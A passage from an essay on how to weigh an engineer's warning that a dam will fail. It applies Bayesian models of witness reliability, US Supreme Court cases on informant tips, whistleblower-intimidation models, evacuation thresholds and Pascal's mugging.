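In the first, someone draws one number from 1,000, and the witness says it was 79. Over a million draws, 79 comes up 1,000 times, and the witness correctly reports it 900 times. On the other 999,000 draws, the witness makes 99,900 errors. If these are spread evenly over the 999 possible wrong numbers, the witness wrongly says "79" only 100 times. So 900 of the 1,000 reports of 79 are true, and a hearer should be 90% confident in any such report.

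In the second, an urn contains one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness says that someone drew the white one. The white ball comes up 1,000 times in a million draws, and the witness again reports it correctly 900 times. On the other 999,000 draws, the witness makes 99,900 errors as before, but now every error is a report of a white ball. Only 900 of the 100,800 reports of a white ball are true, which is about 0.9%.

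The two cases differ in how likely a false report is to take this particular form. A witness who is wrong about the number has 999 wrong answers to choose from, but one who is wrong about a black ball has only one. The likelihood ratio is therefore nearly 9,000 in the first case and 9 in the second. According to Palonen, the philosopher John Earman makes the same point about a witness who says that John Doe has won a lottery. Hearers should ask both how often the witness would be wrong and why the witness would name John Doe.

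The minister should similarly ask why a false report from this engineer would warn of a collapse rather than something else. Suppose the engineer reports to the ministry every day and is wrong on 10% of the days when the dam is sound. An honest but careless engineer might misstate the water level, confuse two drains or get a date wrong, but would seldom announce a collapse by accident. An engineer who wanted to frighten the minister would choose that announcement.

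| Share of false reports that are warnings of collapse | False-alarm rate | Probability of failure, given the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | about 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | about 8.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | about 1.8% |
| All | 10% | about 0.9% |

The engineer is equally accurate overall in every row. A careless engineer's warning is like the lottery report, while a scheming engineer's is like the report of a white ball. A liar who wants the valley cleared will choose one of the very few falsehoods that would produce an evacuation, rather than picking at random from a thousand. But an engineer who lies only to hide faults would hardly ever invent this warning.

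Palonen thinks people should be more open to reports of rare events than Hume was. He assumes that nobody observes the events directly, so a hearer has to learn from reports both how rare the event is and how often reports are wrong. Suppose witnesses report a great many black balls and then one white ball. The agreement among the earlier reports is evidence that white balls are rare, but also that witnesses are accurate, because witnesses who often made mistakes would probably have reported some white balls earlier. The two effects almost cancel out, and the probability that the ball was white approaches 50% as the number of earlier reports grows. It is still about 20% even after three reports of white have turned out to be false.

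This would be encouraging for an engineer who had sent years of routine reports, but it relies on two assumptions that don't fit the dam case very well. Palonen lets the witness's reports alone determine the prior probability, but the minister also has to consider other evidence about how often dams fail. Palonen also assumes that a witness is as likely to mistake white for black as black for white. An engineer who wrote "no change" every day without looking at the instruments would have a uniform record too, and it would be no evidence of the quality of today's warning.

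### Which improbable claims should count against a witness

Some of Hume's modern defenders have argued that an improbable claim should lower a hearer's opinion of whoever makes it. Robert Fogelin imagined a man called Henry who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities. Each is only mildly surprising, but eventually their combined improbability becomes a reason to stop believing him. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, accepts part of this but argues that it matters why the claim is improbable.

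She starts with a fair lottery of 100 tickets and a witness who has a 75% chance of reporting the winner correctly. When the witness says that ticket 1 won, the probability that it did rises from 1% to 75%. The probability that the witness has told the truth stays at 75%, as it was before the report. Any other number would have been just as improbable, so naming ticket 1 doesn't suggest an error.

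Now suppose that the lottery is rigged so that ticket 1 wins 75% of the time, and the other 99 tickets share the remaining 25% equally. The witness says that ticket 2 won. The probability that the witness has told the truth falls from 75% to about 43%, and the probability that ticket 2 won rises from about 0.25% to the same figure. The two probabilities must be equal because the witness has told the truth only if ticket 2 won. A surprising report can therefore be a good reason to trust the speaker less and to take the claim much more seriously than before.

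McGrew calls a claim like this "improbable by type", meaning it is less likely than the alternatives, not just very specific. If someone says that a neighbour called June was walking a collie called Daisy, the details make the story improbable, but any other dog and name would have been improbable too. If Daisy were an elephant, the story would also be less likely than the alternatives. She thinks this distinction is why defenders of miracles can't rely entirely on Price's lottery.

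The engineer is warning of an improbable kind of event, since a dam is far more likely to stand than to fall. But the minister shouldn't count every detail against the warning. A leak in drain 14 is less probable than a leak somewhere, but naming that drain gives no extra reason for doubt if a mistaken or lying engineer would have been equally likely to name any other.

McGrew then gives a witness a motive to lie. The witness announces the winner of a fair lottery, and her brother, who owns ticket 1, has threatened to harm her if she doesn't name it. She also has a conscience and fears prosecution. McGrew assumes that if another ticket has won, the witness still tells the truth 75% of the time, and that 40% of her false reports name her brother's ticket.

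| What the witness says | Probability that she is telling the truth, before and after | Probability that the named ticket won, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother's ticket won | 75% to about 8% | 1% to about 8% |
| Ticket 2 won | 75% to about 83% | 1% to about 83% |

The witness has the same character in both rows. An engineer whose department needs an emergency to survive is like the sister who names her brother's ticket. An engineer who has been hiding faults and will be blamed for them is closer to the sister who names another ticket.

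In McGrew's most complicated case, the witness's brother owns the ticket that wins 75% of the time, and she says that ticket 2 won. Her report is surprising, but it also goes against her interests. The probability that she is telling the truth falls from 82.5% to about 56%, while the probability that ticket 2 won rises from about 0.25% to 56%. When the engineer who hid faults warns of a collapse, that report is also both surprising and against the engineer's interests. The minister may reasonably be less sure than usual that the engineer is right, yet much more worried about the dam than before the warning.

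These calculations assume that the witness has to say something. But the engineer could have kept quiet, which is often the easiest course for someone with faults to hide. If so, a false warning from such an engineer is even less likely than McGrew's figures suggest.

### When a message changes trust in its source

In McGrew's examples, the hearer revises their estimate of the chance that a witness has told the truth on one occasion. Other philosophers have modeled how a report changes a hearer's opinion of the source's general reliability. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known models.

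Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable. A reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable one makes a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts. Let r be the hearer's initial confidence that the source is reliable, and h the prior probability of what it reports. After a positive report, confidence in the source is:

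h × r / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

This is lower than r whenever h is lower than a. A report therefore makes its source seem less reliable if the reported event is less likely than an unreliable source is to report it. Bovens and Hartmann usually set a at 0.5, which treats an unreliable source's report as a coin toss. That would be too high for the engineer, since even a very bad engineer doesn't report a collapse half the time. The table shows the results if the minister is at first 90% confident in the engineer and the prior probability of failure is 1 in 1,000.

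| How often an unreliable engineer would give this warning | Confidence in the engineer after the warning | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1.8% | about 1.9% |
| 1% | about 47% | about 47% |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 90% |

The last row gives the same result as Laplace's lottery. In that row, an unreliable engineer warns of a collapse exactly as often as one is coming, so the warning is no evidence that the engineer is unreliable.

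In Erik Olsson's model, a source's reliability can range from always right to always wrong. A hearer who thinks a source is usually wrong will treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. Suppose the minister began with no idea how accurate the engineer was and then saw eight correct reports in a row. The engineer's expected accuracy would then be 90%. A warning of collapse would make failure only about 0.9% likely, as with Laplace's white ball, because in the model every error on a sound day is a false alarm. The warning would also lower the engineer's expected accuracy to about 82%.

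If the engineer made eight more equally surprising reports about other matters, the engineer's expected accuracy would fall below 50%. The minister would then take the next warning as a sign that the dam was safe, even though nobody had shown any of the earlier reports to be false. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a hearer's initial opinions can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude that neither model explains how a hearer who knows little about a source can work out its reliability from its reports.

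People seem to revise their trust in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of a source from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim. One source was a nurse who recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a bad cough. On average, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12.

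In a companion experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.84 points, while an unreliable one, such as a drug addict recommending Valium, lowered it by 0.72. The drop fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. The participants read short invented stories and had nothing at stake. The experiments also don't show whether people thought a source who said something odd was lying or ignorant. The minister needs to know which, because an ignorant engineer might still read a gauge correctly.

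Lowering trust after a strange claim can protect hearers from liars. Philosophers call the virtue of giving speakers the credibility they deserve testimonial justice, and mostly discuss it as a remedy for prejudice. *Dishonest testimony and the virtue of testimonial justice* also treats it as a defence against dishonesty. It describes a simulation in which agents who reason by a simplified form of Bayes' rule meet several kinds of dishonest agent, to find out how much harm each kind does and whether assigning credibility carefully can limit the harm and identify the dishonest agents. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) simulated a hearer trying to work out how biased a coin is while listening to someone who partly lies about it. That hearer also sees the coin tosses and can compare the lies with them, whereas the minister has to judge the engineer's warning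 before seeing what happens to the dam.

### A true warning that sounds false

A hearer who trusts people less for saying surprising things will also trust them less when those things are true. Palonen's example is Dan Shechtman, who reported in 1984 that he had found a crystal with a structure that scientists thought impossible. Many of them dismissed the finding, but he was right and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

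McGrew warns that her results could become an excuse for believing only what one already believes. Part of the danger comes from counting the same improbability twice. In the middle row of the table for Bovens and Hartmann's model, a warning makes failure 47% likely and lowers confidence in the engineer from 90% to 47%. The minister might then think, "I am less sure of this engineer now, so I should take the warning less seriously." Recalculating from a prior of 1 in 1,000 with the lower confidence would give a probability of failure of only 8.3%. This is a mistake, because the first calculation already allowed for the possibility that the engineer was unreliable.

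The lower confidence would be appropriate for a new warning, though. If the engineer reported next week that a second dam was about to fail, and the prior probability was the same, the minister should put the chance at 8.3% unless the minister had learned more about the first warning. An engineer who found two real emergencies in a short time would therefore be much less convincing about the second. An engineer who expected this might wait for better evidence before reporting the first, and the people in the valley would lose hours they needed.

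More evidence can restore the engineer's credibility, and McGrew shows that it can even raise that credibility above its level before the surprising report. In the same example, the minister's confidence in the engineer would rise to about 99.9% if the dam failed as predicted, but by then it would be too late to evacuate.

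## What can be checked when the central fact cannot

If the dam fails, everyone will know the engineer was right, but the minister has to decide before then. The minister can usually check something else first. The engineer may have said which drain is leaking or what a gauge will read by noon, and a colleague may have seen the same leak. None of this settles whether the dam will fail, and some of it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

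American courts face a similar difficulty with informants. When someone tells the police that there are drugs in a house, officers usually need a warrant to search it, so a judge has to assess the tip without knowing what is inside. The judge needs only "probable cause", a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime. A mistaken search is much less harmful than a mistaken evacuation, so the minister may want stronger evidence than the judge does.

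### Honesty and access

In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for warrants based on an informant's tip: the judge needed some reason to think the informant truthful and some account of how the informant knew. *Spinelli v. United States* (1969) shows how strict this test could be. The FBI had sworn that a reliable informant said William Spinelli was taking bets on two telephones and gave their numbers. Agents had followed Spinelli to a flat with those two telephones. The Court still rejected the warrant, because the FBI hadn't explained why it thought the informant reliable or how the informant knew about the betting. The Court said the tip could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

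The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) replaced the two requirements with a single judgement about all the circumstances, so strength on one could make up for weakness on the other. An informant with an unusually good record of predicting crimes might not have to explain a particular tip fully. The Keeper in Yudkowsky's story needed roughly this allowance from her assembly. If the police doubted an informant's motives, a detailed first-hand description could still give the tip more weight, which is closer to the engineer's position.

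The older test's two parts match the two sources of false alarms, lies and mistakes. If each accounts for half of the engineer's false alarms, ruling out lies would raise the probability of failure only from 8.3% to about 15%, while cutting both lies and mistakes to a tenth of their current level would raise it to 47%. So strength in one part can make up for weakness in the other if a fair probability is enough, but someone who wants to be nearly certain needs both.

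The minister should ask how the engineer knows. An engineer who read the gauge that morning and checked it against a second one is much less likely to be mistaken than one who is repeating what a technician said by phone. But direct access to the facts doesn't stop an engineer from lying, and it makes a convincing lie easier to tell.

### Details that a liar would also get right

The *Gates* case began in May 1978, when police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a local couple, Lance and Susan Gates. The writer claimed they made their living selling drugs. The writer also said that Susan would drive to Florida on 3 May and leave the car for someone to load, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back.

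A detective learned that Lance had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents saw him arrive in Florida and go to a motel room registered to Susan. The next morning they saw him drive north with a woman in a car with Illinois plates. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car when the couple got home.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant, reasoning that an informant who is right about some things is more likely to be right about others. It also thought the writer had probably learned these plans from the couple or someone they trusted. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that plenty of innocent people fly to Florida and drive home with a spouse. He added that the writer had wrongly predicted that Susan would fly back. The majority replied that informants don't have to be infallible.

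The marijuana doesn't prove that the judge assessed the letter well, because a judge has to decide on what is known at the time. Cases like this are also a poor guide to how often such tips are true, because when a search finds nothing, there is usually no prosecution and so no appeal.

The main objection to the Court's reasoning is that a liar can get harmless details right. The couple's side suggested that a "vindictive travel agent" could have written the letter. Justice Byron White had earlier given an example of the problem in a separate opinion in *Spinelli*. An informant says that there are narcotics in a locked safe in a certain flat, and the manager confirms everything about the flat except what is in the safe. White doubted that this made the claim about the narcotics much more believable, since the informant might have heard about the safe from someone else or guessed what it held.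 He still thought the *Gates* warrant was valid, because the travel plans were unusual enough to suggest inside knowledge.

Invented figures can illustrate what checking the travel plans could achieve. Suppose someone who knew the plans would describe them correctly 90% of the time, and someone making everything up would do so 1% of the time.

| Who wrote the letter | Probability before the check | Probability after the plans prove correct |
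|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows about the drugs | 20% | about 49% |
| Someone with a grudge who knows only the travel plans | 20% | about 49% |
| Someone inventing the whole story | 60% | about 2% |

The check more than doubles the probability that the letter is true, which may well be enough for a warrant. But confirming more of the couple's movements could never raise that probability above 50%, because the person with the grudge would know about them too.

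The minister starts where the police were only after their investigation. The engineer obviously knows the dam, so a correct description of drain 14 rules out only a hoaxer who doesn't, and the minister never suspected one. As the Court later held in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a tip must be reliable about the crime itself, not just in identifying the suspect.

A detail is more useful if it would probably be false if the dam were sound. If a caretaker confirms that drain 14 is carrying mud, and drains at sound dams rarely carry mud, the mud is evidence of failure even if the engineer is a liar. It is weaker evidence if muddy drains cause most of the false alarms that honest engineers raise.

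### Predictions that come due first

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court gave particular weight to correct predictions. An anonymous caller had told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a certain block of flats at a certain time, drive a brown station wagon with a broken taillight to Dobey's Motel, and have about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers watched her leave empty-handed and followed her almost to the motel before stopping her. They found marijuana in a locked brown case in the car and, later, three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

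The Court reasoned that anyone could have noticed the car but few people would have known where White was about to go, so the caller probably had inside information. It called the case close, and it approved only a brief stop, which requires less suspicion than a search warrant. Stevens dissented again. He pointed out that White might have worked an evening shift at the motel, and that anyone who knew her well enough to hold a grudge could have made the same prediction. *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny* also criticises the decision for not requiring better proof that an informant knows more than someone's daily routine.

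White's trip to the motel would have been just as predictable if she had carried no drugs. Similarly, if an engineer predicts after a night of rain that the reservoir will rise by noon, a correct prediction is no evidence that the dam is failing, because the reservoir will rise either way. But suppose the engineer predicts that the water pressure under the foundations will double by noon while the reservoir stays level. If this would happen 80% of the time in a failing dam and 5% of the time when the engineer's warning is false, a correct prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and raise the probability of failure from 8.3% to about 59%. An incorrect prediction would lower it to about 1.9%.

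A prediction of this kind can expose mistakes as well as lies if someone else reads a different gauge. The engineer has to make a definite prediction before the reading is taken, because almost any reading can look ominous afterwards. The minister should also find out whether the engineer could make the prediction come true, perhaps by closing a drainage valve. The greatest drawback is the delay, since waiting until noon could use up a quarter of the day that remains, although the ministry could spend those hours finding buses and warning hospitals.

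### A second report

Getting a second engineer's opinion might take only a phone call. The first engineer's warning left the odds of failure at 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%. A second, independent report with the same likelihood ratio of 90 raises the odds to 8,100 to 999, or about 89%. If the second engineer merely copied the first, the probability stays at 8.3%, because the copied report would have followed the first whether or not the dam was failing.

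Independence here means that if the dam is sound, a false alarm from one engineer doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Few pairs of colleagues meet this condition perfectly. In the table, the second engineer sometimes repeats what the first one said and otherwise judges independently.

| Chance that the second engineer only repeats the first | Probability of failure after both warn |
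|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% |
| 1% | about 80% |
| 10% | about 43% |
| 50% | about 14% |
| 100% | about 8.3% |

Even a 10% chance that the second report was copied from the first removes most of its value as evidence. A second report is strong evidence because false alarms are as rare as 1 in 100, and occasional copying makes them much more common.

Two engineers can also make the same error without speaking to each other. They may have read the same faulty gauge, or both may stand to lose their jobs if the department closes. The minister would do better to call an engineer from another organisation who uses different instruments, and to ask what the readings show before mentioning the warning. The answer may count against the first engineer. If the second would also report a real failure nine times in ten, but reports no danger, the probability of failure drops to about 0.9%.

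### Something to lose

In *Gates*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had not required close scrutiny of how an honest citizen knew about a crime when making a false report would have been a crime. The anonymous letter-writer took no such risk. The engineer has given their name, and could take a greater risk by agreeing to forfeit their pension if inspectors later find that the dam was sound.

How much that offer proves depends on whether the engineer's false alarms are mostly lies or mostly mistakes. Suppose engineers who believe their own warnings would accept the condition 90% of the time, and liars 20% of the time. An engineer's acceptance then raises the probability of failure from 8.3% to about 23% if nine-tenths of the false alarms are lies, but only to about 8.9% if nine-tenths are mistakes, because an engineer who has misread a gauge will stake the pension as readily as one who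 has read it correctly.

The engineer should lose the stake only if the warning is false. The Keeper in Yudkowsky's story gave up her life whether or not the danger was real. Her death was good evidence that she believed in it, or at least in her plan, but it gave her no reason to make sure she was right.

### Witnesses who are afraid to speak

The people best placed to support or contradict the engineer may be the ones the engineer can punish. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) modelled a superior who relies on such a witness but can't verify the witness's reports. In their model, a superior who responds too directly to complaints will stop receiving them.

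Suppose an assistant knows whether the engineer is hiding faults. Hiding them is worth 5 to the engineer, and a guilty engineer would lose 10 from an inspection. The engineer threatens to ruin the assistant's career after any inspection. The engineer would lose 40 by carrying out this threat, since it could end the engineer's own career too, but the model assumes the engineer would do it.

- If the ministry inspects only after a complaint, any inspection reveals that the assistant complained. The assistant therefore keeps quiet, no inspection takes place, and the engineer keeps the 5 without ever having to punish anyone.
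- If the ministry also inspects 5% of the time when nobody has complained, the engineer has a 5% chance of losing 50. That costs 2.5 on average, so hiding faults still pays.
- At 10% the expected cost is 5, and the engineer gains nothing by hiding them.

Inspections without complaints give the assistant plausible deniability. They also make the threat less attractive to the engineer, who sometimes has to carry it out against someone who said nothing. In the full model, it can also be best not to inspect after some complaints, so that an inspection reveals even less about who complained.

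Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that something similar happened in Britain. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated a company's accounts only when it received a credible complaint. It then began investigating many companies without one, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. A company's own auditor could now complain without being the obvious suspect. The two economists call this evidence only suggestive, and the panel's new activity may simply have made more people aware of it.

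*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, gives stronger evidence from a field experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. This raised reports of physical harassment by 290% from a rate of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Neither building rapport with the workers nor leaving out which team they belonged to had such an effect.

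A survey can protect workers who complain by recording a random 20% of denials as complaints. The manager can still estimate how many workers really complained. If 1,000 workers answer and the survey records 260 complaints, about 75 are real. But the manager can't tell which 75, and a ministry can't evacuate valleys at random to protect its sources. The method is better suited to finding out, in years without an emergency, whether engineers hide faults.

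A ministry can't tell from a lack of complaints whether its engineers are honest or have scared their assistants into silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the number of complaints under any one policy is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal. Comparing complaints under different policies reveals more. Suppose a ministry doubles its inspection rates, both with and without complaints, and the share of assistants who complain falls from 30% to 10%. The ratio between the two rates hasn't changed, so an engineer can infer exactly as much from an inspection as before about whether the assistant complained. The model then implies that at least 20% of engineers have stopped hiding faults. The ministry learns this without verifying any complaints. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019), the published version of the paper,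 keeps this approach.

### Accusers who need one another

A ministry might try to protect itself from grudges by acting only when several people accuse the same engineer. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how this can make the accusations almost worthless as evidence. In its model, a person in power can wrong several others, each of whom knows only about their own case. Accusers suffer retaliation if there are too few accusations for a conviction, and some want a conviction whether or not they have been wronged.

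Consider an engineer in charge of two sections of the dam, each with its own supervisor. The ministry imposes a severe penalty for hiding faults, but only if both supervisors complain. The engineer can reduce the risk by hiding a fault in one section at most. Suppose the engineer hides a fault 40% of the time and chooses either section equally often. A supervisor who has seen a hidden fault then knows that the other has nothing to report, and will probably expect to be alone in complaining. A supervisor who has seen nothing should raise the probability of a hidden fault in the other section from 20% to 25%.

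So the supervisor with a true complaint has less reason to expect support than the one with only a grudge, which discourages true accusations and encourages false ones. If both supervisors complain, at least one must be wrong about their own section. The calculation that turned 8.3% into 89% doesn't apply to them, because their accusations are about different faults.

Pei and Strulovici find that when there are several potential accusers, accusations become almost uninformative as the penalty grows, and wrongdoing remains common. With only one potential accuser, a severe penalty makes the accusation informative and wrongdoing rare. The model relies on offenders deliberately limiting how many people they wrong, and it allows for only a few who wrong everyone they can.

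Milder penalties can help, because one accusation may then be enough for a conviction. It can also help to judge each accusation separately, instead of asking whether the accused probably did something wrong to someone. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find that combining this approach with severe punishment makes reports highly informative and offences infrequent. But judging accusations separately can convict some people who are less likely to be guilty of anything than others who go free, as they discuss in the earlier version.

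Two engineers who warn of the same collapse are in a better position because they are looking at the same dam, so if one sees a problem, the other is more likely to have seen it too. But each may still be afraid of being the only one to report it. Suppose a ministry announces that it will evacuate only if two engineers ask for it. If each would independently report a real failure 90% of the time, both will do so 81% of the time. If fear of being alone lowers each engineer's rate to 50%, both will report only 25% of the time. A minister can ask for a second report and still protect the first engineer if none comes.

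### When a precaution removes the evidence

Suppose the minister has just enough time to drain the reservoir as well as evacuate, and the dam is still standing the next day. The engineer can say that draining saved it, while a critic can say that it was never in danger. With the reservoir drained, the dam would have survived whether or not it had been failing, so its survival has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the warning was true stays at 8.3%.

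A partial precaution also removes most of the evidence. If lowering the water would save a failing dam 70% of the time, the dam's survival reduces the probability that the warning was true only to about 5.9%. Evacuation preserves the evidence because it protects people without protecting the dam. If the minister had cleared the valley without lowering the water, a dam that stood through the following day would have been strong evidence against the engineer.

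This gives a dishonest engineer a reason to recommend draining. The audit rule deters lies only if an audit might expose them, so if nobody can ever show that the warning was false, no penalty is large enough. The engineer could raise the same alarm every few years, and the ministry's files would contain warnings followed by dams that didn't fail, just as they would if every warning had been right.

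The minister can preserve some evidence by acting quickly. Before the water goes down, someone outside the department can copy the instrument records and photograph the drains, and the engineer can write down what inspectors should find in the foundations. A large cavity where water has washed out the soil would still be there after draining, and the engineer would have difficulty explaining its absence. But experts who agree about the size of a cavity could still disagree about whether the dam would have lasted another day or another ten years.

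The ministry could learn more about the engineer's warnings by leaving some reservoirs full, but that would risk the lives of the people below them. An honest engineer may therefore save a valley several times without ever being able to prove it. A new minister who reads the files will see what it cost to drain the reservoirs, and may decide that the engineer is too easily alarmed.

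## Acting on a catastrophic report without believing it

After checking what there is time to check, the minister may still think the engineer is probably wrong. Some people hold that the minister should evacuate the valley anyway if a failure is likely enough to justify it, without first deciding whether the engineer is honest or even whether the dam is failing. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, although hardly any of them expect one.

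### The action threshold

Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit, counting the road accidents, the hospital transfers and the lost work, and would prevent a loss of 100 if the dam failed. If p is the probability of failure, evacuating prevents an average loss of 100 × p. It is worth doing when:

100 × p > 1, which means p > 1%

Acting is justified when the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If the engineer's false-alarm rate is 1%, a warning makes failure about 8.3% likely, and the minister should evacuate despite thinking the odds are 11 to 1 against a flood. If the rate is 10%, failure is only about 0.9% likely, and the minister should not evacuate.

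A minister who acted on every warning from the better engineer would order 10,890 evacuations in a million days like this one. About 92% of them would be unnecessary, but all the evacuations together would cost 10,890 and prevent losses of 90,000.

With this threshold, the minister also needs to know less about the engineer. A warning justifies an evacuation as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 8.9%. If the past days resemble today, thirty-three daily reports without a false alarm are enough to establish that at the 95% level. Establishing a rate of 0.1% would take eight years of such reports.

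An evacuation order is worth less if people ignore it. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model an authority that receives an uncertain sign of danger and residents who then decide whether to obey. The authority should give the order if the probability of danger is at least:

(r × w + c) / (r × (1 − h) × d)

Here r is the chance that residents leave, w is the cost of their leaving, c is the cost of giving the order, d is the harm if they stay, and h is the chance that the harm reaches them even if they leave. If w is 0.8, c is 0.2, d is 100 and h is zero, the threshold is 1% when everyone obeys, 1.2% when half do and 2.8% when a tenth do.

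*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to forecasts from seismic data at five volcanoes. For Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the paper estimates that acting on the forecasts would have reduced losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. The precaution was inexpensive because it meant temporarily closing the trails and summit. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single past eruption.

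At Ruapehu in New Zealand, no eruption during the study hurt anyone, and by the end the precautions had cost more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues argue that such a quiet period can be a time of growing risk rather than safety. A minister who reviewed only the last ten years could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### When acting on alarms produces more of them

Once engineers see that a minister follows this rule, they know that anyone who can make a disaster seem just over 1% likely can get a valley evacuated. Some people will want that for their own reasons. If the policy raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, a warning will no longer make a disaster likely enough to meet the threshold.

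The table compares policies over a million days. In the third row, the minister evacuates only if an independent gauge supports the warning. The gauge does so for 80% of real failures and 5% of false alarms.

| Policy | False-alarm rate | Evacuations | Losses prevented, minus the cost of evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate on every warning | 1% | 10,890 | 79,110 |
| Evacuate on every warning | 10% | 100,800 | −10,800 |
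| Evacuate only if the gauge agrees | 10% | 5,715 | 66,285 |
| Ignore every warning | Any | 0 | 0 |

The minister therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate of an engineer who expects the minister to act. A record from years when ministers ignored warnings is a poor guide, because nobody then had much to gain from a false warning.

Ignoring every warning would also be unstable, because engineers would stop inventing failures, their warnings would become credible again, and the minister would have a reason to act on them. In theory, the two sides could reach an equilibrium in which the minister acts on some warnings and dishonest engineers lie just often enough to keep the probability of failure after a warning at 1%. But an evacuation would then prevent, on average, exactly as much loss as it costs, so the ministry would be no better off than if it had no engineers to warn it. It would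 do better to make lying harder or less profitable, as the gauge does.

The problem is more serious the more engineers would gain from an evacuation. The tenfold rise is an invented figure, and an engineer with a good job may have little reason to risk that job on a false alarm that inspectors could expose. The objection is much stronger when the person raising the alarm is anonymous or has nothing to lose.

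### Pascal's mugging

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a speaker can lower it by claiming a bigger loss. Suppose the engineer's warning is 0.9% likely to be true, just below the 1% threshold. If the engineer adds that the flood would wreck a chemical works, doubling the loss to 200, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the minister evacuates the valley. If the loss were 10,000, the minister would have to evacuate after a wet week even without a report from the engineer.

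*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an extreme version of this, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill more people than anyone could count if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but for any fixed probability that it is real, however small, a large enough number of victims makes the expected harm of refusing greater than the loss of five dollars.

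*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal admits there may be a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and would use them to keep any promise. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

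Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), he puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at:

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

The expected gain is then less than a millionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. But the mugger can fairly ask whether Pascal has any reason for choosing this formula apart from wanting to keep his wallet.

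The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should be more sceptical of a claim that others' lives depend on them the more lives it involves, because very few people can decide the fate of enormous numbers of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to penalise such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. Hanson's adjustment would matter little to the minister, who really is responsible for thousands of lives.

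Hiller and Hasan propose a different answer, which they call "many muggers". For every fantastic reward that Pascal might get by paying, there are others that he might get by keeping the wallet. He overlooks them only because nobody has mentioned them. If the two sets are symmetrical, they cancel out. This seems a good reason to refuse the mugger, but it gives the minister no reason to ignore the engineer, because there is no comparable reason to think that evacuating the valley would make the dam fail.

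Other replies concern policy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that anyone who gives in to such tiny probabilities will face endless demands "once word gets around". A later post, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, recommends committing in advance to ignore blackmail, but concedes that this doesn't answer Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward. Such a commitment doesn't help the minister either, since the engineer isn't threatening to break the dam.

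The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, although it also requires a very small probability. A chance of 8.3%, or even 0.9%, is far larger than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The minister can also estimate the loss from maps and population records, without relying on the engineer's word about the chemical works.

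### A gun, a bomb and an anonymous caller

American judges have had to decide whether a greater danger justifies acting on a weaker report. On 13 October 1995, an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Two officers found three black men there, frisked them all, and found a gun on the one in a plaid shirt, a 15-year-old whom the courts called J.L. Apart from the call, the officers had no reason to suspect him.

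In *State of Florida v. J.L.* (1999), a brief supporting Florida, the Department of Justice argued that judges should consider how large and immediate the reported danger was. It gave the examples of a man outside a federal building with a bomb and a man outside a primary school with a sawn-off shotgun. Officers who can't frisk such a man can only talk to him and risk being shot, or watch him until he uses the weapon. This is essentially the argument for a low threshold, since a frisk is a small imposition compared with a shooting. The department thought that caller identification and laws against false reports would deter malicious calls.

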